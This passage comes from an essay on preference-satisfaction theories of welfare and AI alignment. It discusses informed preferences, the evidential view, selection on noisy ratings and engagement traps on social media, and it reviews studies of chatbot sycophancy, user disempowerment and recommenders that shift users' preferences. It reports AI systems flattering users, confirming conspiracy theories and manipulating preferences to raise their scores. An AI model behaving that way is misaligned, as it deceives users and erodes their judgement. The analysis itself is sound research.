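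To test that assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays at the front. They then imagine "SuperReasoner", who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If nothing else does either, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices could therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do.

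Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions this critique. He thinks that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that Joe prefers fruit without assuming an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply that Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but when hungry in the cafeteria he might equally regret being unable to afford it. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

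They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. We can rank tariffs by price whatever the customer's state of mind, but we have no similar way to rank cake and fruit. So their argument shows that a purified ranking may not exist, but not that it never does. Elena's belief that the pain will last for months is an ordinary mistake. If she knows the facts and agrees to the operation in the surgeon's office but refuses it every night, she is more like Joe.

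### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli abandons the ideal version as untenable but defends the informed version against five objections. One is the objection about inner agents, to which he replies that the theory sets conditions on people's preferences and makes no claim about the mental process behind them. For example, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks options only when a person's choices agree, or when the analyst can show that the person misread the available information. It doesn't assume that the person has a complete hidden ranking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* similarly argues that purification can do without an inner agent if we understand rationality as structural rather than procedural.

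This reply works if we are willing to leave cake and fruit unranked for Joe. But the cafeteria was supposed to use purification to find out which of the two is better for him, and it can't do that if they are unranked.

Critics also doubt that anyone could find out people's informed preferences in practice. Fumagalli answers that people are rarely so inconsistent that it can't be done. Analysts can build on the choices that are consistent, and ask factual questions to check that people understood their options. People are often willing to revise choices that form a loop once someone points it out. If a person's valuation depends on the framing, analysts can still give a range. For instance, if the two medians in the mug experiment were one student's valuations, we could say that a mug is a good buy for that student at $2 and a bad one at $10, but we couldn't say which it is at $5.

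Hausman and McPherson raise the more basic objection that preferring something doesn't make it better for us, whatever conditions we place on the preference. Fumagalli replies that satisfying informed preferences benefits people in many cases that nobody disputes, and that every theory of welfare has disputed cases. He also argues that well-informed and consistent preferences tend to bring higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than mistaken ones.

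All of this could be true even if informed preferences were only a reliable *sign* of what is good for people. To say that satisfying them tends to increase welfare, we need some other way to tell how much welfare people have. Fumagalli objects that anyone who treats preferences as a sign needs a theory of welfare to know when the sign is reliable. That may be a problem for his opponents, but it doesn't show that welfare consists in getting what one prefers.

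Critics also complain that defenders of the theory don't agree on what a preference is. Some mean a mental attitude, and others mean a pattern in what people choose. Fumagalli thinks economists can use different conceptions for different purposes. This is reasonable when they are building models, but Elena's welfare presumably doesn't change when an economist switches models.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma and others want to replace preferences with the more fundamental desires that people reason from. Fumagalli answers that economists can instead refine preferences by separating those that depend on beliefs from those that don't. He adds that desires can be vague and that defenders of the desire-based view disagree about which desires count. These are fair criticisms of that view, but the informed-preference view could still be wrong.

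### Machines that idealise

The best-known version of this idea in AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree. Making people more like who they wish they were goes beyond giving them better information, since it alters their characters.

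Gwern thinks the proposal is similar enough to full-information theories that the objections to them apply here too. A powerful machine might compare far more lives than a human adviser could, but more computing power wouldn't solve the problem raised by Shemmer's convert. If the same information could lead Elena to several outlooks, the machine has to decide which of these Elenas to consult. It could avoid this choice by acting only where they all agree, but then it would have no guidance where they disagree.

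A reader of Gwern's post distinguishes coherent extrapolated volition from full-information theories, on which a good life *consists* in what the idealised self would choose. On this reading, coherent extrapolated volition is a way of consulting idealised people to find out which values to adopt. Its proponents can therefore treat these people as better judges without claiming that their wishes make anything good. Enoch's objection then has less force, but it still matters whether idealised people would in fact be better judges.

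A more modest system would predict what a single user would want on reflection. For example, a developer could give people the relevant facts, ask for their preferences again a day later, and train a reward model on the second set of answers. For patients like Elena, the developer would have to decide which facts to include, whether to ask in the surgeon's office or at night, and whether fear is an error or part of what the patient cares about.

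We can't settle these questions by observing Elena's behaviour. Gabriel writes that aligning AI with informed preferences means applying a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences we observe, so the approach is "no longer strictly empiricist". Whoever designs the filter has to judge what is good for people or what they ought to care about. Two developers with identical records of Elena's choices could build systems that give her surgeon opposite advice if one treated her fear as an error and the other treated it as a preference.

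## Preferences as evidence of welfare, and what happens when a machine optimises them

Preferences can help us measure welfare even if welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them. Hausman and McPherson defend cost-benefit analysis on this ground. On their *evidential view*, people's preferences indicate what is good for them, much as the mercury in a thermometer indicates how warm a room is. They think preferences are reliable evidence provided that people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests, which usually means being well informed.

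The conditions deal with several cases that trouble preference theories of welfare. The thirsty man by the polluted river is a poor judge of the water because he doesn't know it is polluted. Omar, who paid £100 out of duty to help free a prisoner, was not looking after his own interests, and neither was Overvold's father. An economist who holds the evidential view can disregard these preferences without revising the definition of welfare. The grass-counter is a harder case because he is looking after himself and knows the facts. Whether he is a good judge of what serves him depends on whether counting grass is good for him.

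Hersch, following Hausman's later work, states the conditions more precisely. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent to judge which is good for them, and choose with their own good in mind. A woman who refuses a drink laced with arsenic presumably meets all three. If she drinks it because she has never heard of arsenic, she has a false belief. If she drinks it to convince the authorities that millions of people have arsenic in their water supply, she isn't aiming at her own good. Hersch adds that a smoker who knows smoking is bad for her but continues through weakness of will isn't aiming at her own good either, even though she isn't acting for the sake of others.

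An AI developer could adopt the same view. They could train a model on users' ratings because they believe highly rated answers tend to be the ones that benefit people, without believing that a high rating is itself a benefit.

### Checking the evidence

Hausman and McPherson defend using preferences as evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argued that their defence is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best available. Showing this seems to require an independent idea of how well off people are, but Hausman and McPherson wanted welfare economics not to depend on any philosophical theory of welfare.

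Hausman proposes relying on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Nearly everyone accepts them, whatever theory of welfare they hold. But if economists already know what is good for people, they don't need to study anyone's choices. Hersch therefore suggests using platitudes for calibration. Economists would check whether people choose well when it is clear from a platitude which option is better. If they do, economists would trust their choices in similar cases where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

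Hersch accepts this step for the sake of argument but objects that other measures of welfare pass the same test. Life-satisfaction surveys, in which people rate their satisfaction with their lives as a whole, also agree with the platitudes most of the time. Like choices, these surveys have known faults. For example, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives. If the platitudes support both measures and the two disagree about a policy, the evidential view gives no reason to trust choices over surveys.

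One of Hersch's examples is Redelmeier and Kahneman's study of colonoscopies. Patients' overall judgements of the procedure had almost no correlation with how long it took (0.03), but a fairly strong correlation (0.67) with the average of the pain at its worst and the pain over the last three minutes.

Suppose one procedure causes pain of 6 out of 10 for five minutes, and another is identical but continues for three more minutes at a pain of 2. The longer one contains more pain in total, 36 units against 30. But the patients' rule averages the worst pain and the final pain, so the longer procedure scores 4 and the shorter one scores 6. Patients who follow the rule will prefer the longer procedure, although it includes all the pain of the shorter one and more. A hedonist will say that they are worse off with it. Someone who gives more weight to people's own verdicts on their experiences may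 disagree, and truisms about welfare don't settle which view is right.

Hersch's other example comes from the economist Richard Easterlin, who found that richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker across countries and over time. Other economists dispute this. If Easterlin is right, a government that measures welfare by income will value economic growth far more than one that uses happiness surveys.

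Hersch grants that the measures mostly recommend the same policies. That agreement may be good enough for an official choosing between a few ordinary options. It is less adequate for a machine that optimises one measure, because the machine searches a huge range of options for the one with the highest score. An option can score highly because it is good for people or because the measure overrates it, and the search favours both kinds of option.

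### Selecting hard on an imperfect signal

A simple model shows when this matters. Let W be the welfare that an answer brings to a user, and let S be the signal that the machine goes by, such as the user's rating. The signal equals welfare plus an error E:

S = W + E

Assume that W and E are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero. Then the average welfare of answers with a given signal is:

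expected W given S = S × var(W) / (var(W) + var(E))

Here var is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity is spread. With normal distributions, the best estimate of W is a fixed multiple of S, and that multiple is the covariance of W and S divided by the variance of S. Because the error is independent of welfare, the covariance is var(W) and the variance of S is var(W) + var(E), which gives the formula.

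If welfare and error have equal variance, the multiple is one half. An answer that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, and the other 2 is error. A machine that takes scores at face value will consistently overestimate welfare, but picking the highest score is still its best choice because expected welfare rises with S. More error shrinks the gains but never turns them into losses.

This result depends on the shape of the errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution (the bell curve). Suppose raters judge almost every answer exactly right, but overrate one in 1,000 and underrate another one in 1,000, both by enormous and widely varying amounts. The table shows the average welfare of the highest-scoring answer as the machine chooses from more candidates. Welfare has a variance of 1 in both columns, and so does the normally distributed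 error.

| Candidates | Welfare of the top answer, normal errors | Welfare of the top answer, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When rating errors are rare but huge, the signal works better at first because it is nearly always right. But 10,000 candidates almost certainly include some that raters wildly overrate, and the most overrated one is selected. On average, it produces no more welfare than an answer picked at random. A developer who checked 500 answers by hand would have a 61% chance of finding none of the overrated ones, and would then conclude that the ratings were excellent.

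If welfare has heavier tails than error, however, an extremely high score usually belongs to an extremely good answer, and selecting harder keeps improving welfare. Developers can also select less hard, for example by stopping training early, which is like choosing from 100 candidates instead of 10,000. They would still have to know roughly where welfare starts to fall, and they can't tell this from the signal, which keeps rising.

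So far the machine has only chosen among existing errors, but it may also be able to create them. Suppose it can either spend an hour checking its facts, which raises W by 1, or learn to flatter the user, which raises E by 3 and lowers W by 1. Checking facts raises the signal by 1 and flattery raises it by 2, so a machine trained on the signal will learn to flatter, and its users will become worse off as its score improves. Ratings the developer collected before the machine flattered anyone would not reveal this problem, because the users were then good judges, in Hausman and McPherson's terms, and the flattery later made them worse ones.

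### A product that its users would pay to abolish

Social media companies have used people's behaviour as a signal for longer than AI developers have. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied what that behaviour reveals about TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participating students at the university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked what a student would pay, or would need to receive, for all the participating students to deactivate together.

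The students' answers could have real consequences. In the first part, for example, the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have offers to leave | $39 | $37 |
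| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Economists usually value a product by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. By this measure, a month of TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. But the average user would pay $24 for a month in which nobody on campus had it. If we take both figures at face value, being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is $79 worse than nobody having it. The $55 is the part of that loss that users avoid by staying on. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them given what others do and everyone ends up worse off. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

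The students can meet both of Hausman and McPherson's conditions by being perfectly well informed and thinking only of themselves. Their choice to stay is good evidence that staying is better for them than leaving on their own, but it isn't evidence that the platform makes them better off. An observer who sees only who logs in cannot tell whether the students benefit from the platform or stay only because leaving on their own would be worse.

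A platform that maximises use can therefore succeed either by making the product better to use or by making it worse *not* to use. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles. This may sell iPhones by attaching a stigma to the alternative, without making the iPhone any better. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports research at UNSW Business School that likewise concludes that platforms can keep people without addicting them, as long as leaving is worse than staying.

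The researchers repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps, where one person's use does little harm to non-users. Students placed a large positive value on these apps even when asked about everyone giving them up. According to a later brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*, only 5% said they would rather live in a world without them. For products like these, people's willingness to keep using a product seems to be a decent guide to whether it is good for them.

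The figures for social media are uncertain, partly because only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and these may be the people who most wanted a break. Students also put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at about 45%, though those who thought it likelier valued the platform's existence even less. Asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two platforms in the deactivation study. The evidence that the trap exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

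The experiment compares two preferences, one about leaving TikTok while others stay and one about everyone leaving. The second is better evidence about whether the platform benefits its users, because it concerns a world without the platform. Nobody measured welfare directly, for example by checking whether students were happier, healthier or closer to their friends after a month without TikTok. The experiment still gives some support to the evidential view, because the researchers found the fault in one preference measure by asking about another preference.

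### Clicks against answers

On most platforms, an algorithm selects what people see by predicting what they will click on, share or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

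Overall, people preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, so clicks were of some use as a guide to what people wanted to see. For political tweets, the preference reversed, and people rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. These tweets were also much angrier. Across all topics, the algorithm's choices contained more hostility towards the other political side, and people felt worse about that side after reading them.

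Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their tweets. So for politics, the company's measure of success rose while users' stated satisfaction fell. This fits the model, since an angry tweet can attract replies from people who would rather not have seen it.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's list, and more happiness. It also contained less political hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less abuse of the reader's own side. The amount of abuse aimed at the other side was about the same. People who get what they say they want may therefore hear even less from those who disagree with them. But each list drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which the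 algorithm had chosen, so a list drawn from all of Twitter might look different.

The study measured momentary feelings and whether people wanted more tweets like the ones they had read, neither of which is the same as welfare. Someone may be right to want to read about an injustice even though it makes them angry. A tweet that makes a reader think worse of their political opponents may harm those opponents, or the country, more than the reader. It is also unclear whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues discuss experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues found that changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after two weeks to three months.

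### Flattery

People rate chatbots as well as use them, and a rating is a more deliberate signal than a click. Ratings are still biased in a predictable way, because people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users more than is warranted.

OpenAI accidentally demonstrated the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because tests with a small group of users had looked good.

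Sycophancy is common in language models, and the withdrawn update was an extreme case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than other people did.

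The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top answer on Reddit said the lack of bins meant people should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

To find out how such answers affect people, Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants each discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants who got the flattering version were more convinced that they had been in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot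 again for such questions. The effects on participants' judgement were larger in another experiment, in which 804 people each imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a chatbot's answer to it.

A company that went by quality ratings or return visits would choose the flattering chatbot. Participants also described the flattering version as objective and fair about as often as the critical one, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery. They wanted an outside opinion on their conflict and gave high ratings to a chatbot that only appeared to offer one, which violates the condition that people be good judges.

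However, the experiments do not show that the flattered participants were worse off. The comparison chatbot told people they were wrong, so we can't tell how much flattery raised confidence and how much criticism lowered it. In the live experiment, nobody knew who was really at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the chat and did not find out whether anyone's friendship suffered. Comfort is also worth something, and a hedonist would weigh the pleasure of reassurance against any damage to the relationship. The results still show that approval can rise while the quality of advice falls, at least in the four Reddit disputes, which the researchers chose because human readers had found the poster to be in the wrong.

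### What users rate highly, and what they regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in real use. Most of the team work at Anthropic or did the research with its data. They used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by whether they could *disempower* the user: by giving the user false beliefs, replacing the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or leading the user to act against their own values. In one common pattern, people asked what to text a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's wording unchanged.

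Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even that rate would involve a great many people. The cases were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health, where no program can check the answer and developers have to rely most on human judgement.

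Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The comparison is limited because only some users leave ratings, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Still, we would expect lower ratings if users had noticed and disliked what was happening.

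The team also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, and the preference model sometimes scored those answers above the alternatives. This suggests that the error in people's ratings can persist in a model trained to look for more than approval, though the test didn't measure how often the model would favour such answers with ordinary prompts.

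*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of human autonomy and "engagement hacking" among the existing failures of alignment, and warns that the preferences used in training need not match people's flourishing. Sharma and colleagues are more cautious about their own data, allowing that the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer to someone else. If so, a preference theorist could say that these users got what they wanted, while an objective list theorist who counts autonomy as a good would say that they still lost something. The team's definition of disempowerment is closer to the objective list view of welfare than to the preference view.

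The ratings were partly right. Some users reported that they had already acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, with comments like "it wasn't me". These conversations had far fewer thumbs-up than average. As the evidential view predicts, approval fell where people could see that the advice had gone badly.

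But conversations in which users had come to believe something false got more thumbs-up than average. Some of these people had ended relationships or lost money because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, and most of them went on believing it. A developer could ask for ratings a week later, which would probably catch more of the messages users regretted. It wouldn't catch the false beliefs, because the people who hold them don't know anything has gone wrong.

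## Preferences that change, and machines that change them

When Claude users picked up a false belief in a conversation and then gave the conversation a thumbs-up, their ratings partly reflected its effect on them. Something similar can happen with preferences. A machine that can affect what people want can score well on preference satisfaction either by satisfying the preferences they already have or by changing those preferences to match what it provides.

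### Learning and wanting something else

Some preferences change only because people learn new facts. A man who orders prawns every Friday will stop when he learns he is allergic to them, but he wanted to stay well all along. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, a machine can handle such cases by aiming to satisfy people's informed preferences.

Other changes alter what a person ultimately wants. People drift away from old ambitions, convert to a religion, or practise an art until they come to love it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change. The later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so correcting for ignorance doesn't determine which a machine should satisfy.

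In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence from psychology that preferences change all the time. As people age, they tend to care more about meaningful relationships. After a hard choice, they often come to value the option they chose more, mainly when their initial preference was weak. People also express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. A machine that learns people's preferences by asking about them may therefore also help to form them.

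It is often hard to tell whether someone's preferences have changed or they have only learned what they already liked. Suppose a man who dislikes jazz hears it every evening for a year because his music app keeps playing it, and ends up loving it. He may have discovered a taste he already had, or the app may have given him a new one, and his listening history would be the same in either case.

### Past, present and future selves

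When someone's ultimate wants change, it is unclear whether the old ones still count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit says that when he was young, he wanted most of all to be a poet. Some desires are conditional on our still having them later, such as a wish to swim tonight if we still feel like it. Parfit's desire to be a poet had no such condition. He later lost it, though he thought no less of poetry. If satisfying desires is what matters, he seems to have a reason to write poems now because he wanted to be a poet so strongly for years, but most of us find that hard to believe.

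Ignoring all past desires is not obviously right either. Someone who has refused meat on principle for forty years may ask for it once dementia has erased the principle, and many relatives would hesitate to serve it.

Future preferences raise a different problem, because they can depend on the choice itself. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences both teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman without children can't work out the expected utility of becoming a parent by imagining it. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to use her current preferences or the ones she would have as a mother.

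One reply to the problem of imagination is that Kate can ask other parents and estimate how likely she is to be glad. Paul thinks that someone who bases such a personal choice on statistics about other people isn't choosing authentically. She suggests that Kate instead ask herself whether she wants to find out who she would become. A machine with records of millions of parents could give Kate an excellent forecast, but it wouldn't settle how much her future gladness should count against what she wants now.

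Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, treats the choice as a group decision. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes a person's past, present and future selves as a collective, in which the present self decides on the group's behalf for now. The present self owes something to future selves because its decisions affect them, and perhaps to past selves because their sacrifices put it where it is. Pettigrew's rule is to take a weighted average of these selves' values and choose the option that scores highest.

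Suppose Kate now rates a childless life at 6 and parenthood at 3. If she had a child, she would come to rate parenthood at 9, and if she didn't, her ratings would stay the same. Ignoring her past selves, suppose her future self gets weight w and her present self gets 1 − w. Parenthood then scores 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w, and the childless life scores 6. She should have a child if w is more than a half.

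But there is no neutral way to choose w. Cardiff University's post says that the present self may be allowed "a bit more weight", which is enough here to make Kate stay childless. The mother she might become would probably want a higher w. The two selves could average the weights they propose, but they would then have to decide how much each proposal counts. The calculation also assumes that the present Kate's 3 and the future Kate's 9 are on the same scale, which is as hard to justify as comparing two people's utilities.

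A person can leave partly open how much weight to give her own future, but a machine that acts for her needs a number, or at least a rule, and whoever supplies it decides part of how she lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that dividing a person into selves at different times ignores what unites those selves. Kate may see having a child as part of the life she is trying to lead, rather than as a deal with a future self who is a stranger to her.

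### When the reward function is part of the state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give these problems a mathematical form. The usual model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the state has a second part, θ. This stands for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the machine's action affects both parts of the next state:

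T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that, after action a, the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. The assistance game also used θ for the human's preferences, but there θ was fixed and the machine only had to discover it, whereas here the machine can change it. Carroll and colleagues assume the machine knows all the reward functions and how they change, so better inference would not solve the problems that follow.

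Suppose a recommender chooses what Iris watches for ten days. By her present preferences, her usual content scores 5 a day and some other content scores −5. One day of the other content would permanently change her preferences. By her new preferences, the other content scores 10 a day and her usual content scores 2.

| Preferences used for scoring | Ten days of usual content | Ten days of other content |
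|---|---|---|
| Those she has on each day | 50 | 85 |
| Her initial preferences | 50 | −50 |
| Her shifted preferences | 20 | 100 |

The 85 comes from one bad day at −5 and nine good ones at 10. A machine that scores each day by the preferences Iris has that day will show her content she dislikes, because she will soon like it. The present Iris thinks this policy is terrible, even for the days on which she would enjoy the content, while the shifted Iris thinks it is the best policy and was right from the first day. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every preference the person could come to have. Adding θ to the state lets the machine predict how Iris will change, but doesn't settle whether it should score policies by her present preferences or her shifted ones.

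Over a shorter period, the machine would gain less by shifting her preferences. Over three days both policies score 15, and over two days the usual content scores 10 and the other policy 5. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent shift between them. Suppose the person's long-run average reward is higher after the shift than it could be without it. Then a machine that scores each moment by the preferences of that moment will cause the shift, provided it plans far enough ahead.

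Planning only a short way ahead isn't always safer. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people distrust the site later. A machine that plans one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead can detect the loss of trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Iris, on the assumption that without the machine she would keep watching her usual content and keep the same preferences. The practices in the last column match the objectives only approximately.

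| Objective | Preferences that do the scoring | Content it picks for Iris | Closest practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has on each day | Other | Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Other | RLHF, where people judge an answer after reading it |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Usual | Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it over long interactions |
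| Natural-shift reward | Those she would have had without the machine | Usual | Research on recommenders that limit their own influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has on each day, but the machine must not change how they develop | Usual | New proposal |
| Myopic reward | Today's, ignoring all later days | Usual | Recommenders that look one step ahead; RLHF on single replies |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Coherent extrapolated volition; correcting for biases |
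| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Usual | New proposal |

Final reward favours influence even more than real-time reward does. It scores the other content at 100, because Iris ends up with the shifted preferences, and her usual content at 50, because she keeps her original ones. The bad first day no longer counts against the shift. RLHF resembles this objective when an answer can change what raters think before they judge it, for example by flattering them.

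Initial reward seems to protect Iris only because the reward model was fitted before her preferences shifted. If a developer had fitted it afterwards, the machine would show her the other content forever, and would shift her preferences back if she changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses some unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might have come to question them himself. Updating the reward model may not help, since someone who is locked in may express the same preferences again.

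Even if the machine uses only initial preferences, it still has a reason to change people. In a version of Parfit's case, Derek longs to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy, and he never gets round to it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every day at −10, but the assistant keeps him writing because that is what he originally wanted.

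*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender had an incentive to change users' preferences, and did so. The simulated users' preferences drifted towards whatever the users expected to be easiest to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, and therefore easier to engage. A recommender trained to plan ahead scored 7.49 when measured by users' preferences at each moment, compared with 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. When measured by users' initial preferences, it scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the other.

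The researchers then trained the forward-looking recommender on a mixture of three scores, based on users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed from seeing random content. Its score by current preferences fell to 5.28, but its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. Giving up some engagement therefore prevented most of the damage. The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting its users' preferences. The results therefore show that ordinary training can find such an incentive where it exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms.

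### No worse by any preference

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is the most cautious. It requires a policy π to be *unambiguously desirable*, which means that every preference the person might come to have must rate it at least as highly as the machine doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as scored by θ. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks a Pareto efficient one, treating the person's possible preferences as if they belonged to different people. This rule still allows a machine to change people if the change leaves them no worse off as judged by each of their possible selves.

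If Iris would watch her usual content anyway, each day of other content loses her 10 points by her initial preferences, so even one day of it fails the test. The only policy that passes is the one that changes nothing. The shifted Iris would gain 80 points from the other content, but that gain doesn't count against leaving things as they are, because under this criterion a preference can rule out a change but can't require one.

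The answer depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing, and someone has to choose that baseline. Suppose that without the machine Iris would watch nothing, which scores 0 by both sets of preferences. Five days of each kind of content then total 0 by her initial preferences and 60 by her shifted ones, so this mixture passes. It is also Pareto efficient, because any other mixture is worse by one set of preferences. The machine may now shift her on the first day, so she has less protection even though only the baseline has changed.

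With most baselines, the criterion is likely to forbid too much. It counts every preference that *some* policy could produce, including those that only policies the machine would never follow could produce. If a machine could talk Iris into despising exercise, the Iris who despises exercise can veto its advice to go for a run. A more persuasive machine can bring about more preferences, so there are more possible vetoes and the machine is allowed to do less. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. They suggest this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

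### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. A criterion that usually recommends inaction is therefore of little use for systems that will affect people whatever they do. They propose that a machine should aim at a person's well-being over time, which in their account includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. It may use only policies that meet five constraints:

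- It doesn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person, looking back at the end, doesn't strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
- It shifts the person's preferences only so far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- It doesn't increase the factual errors on which the person's preferences depend.
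- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it keeps the person's options open.

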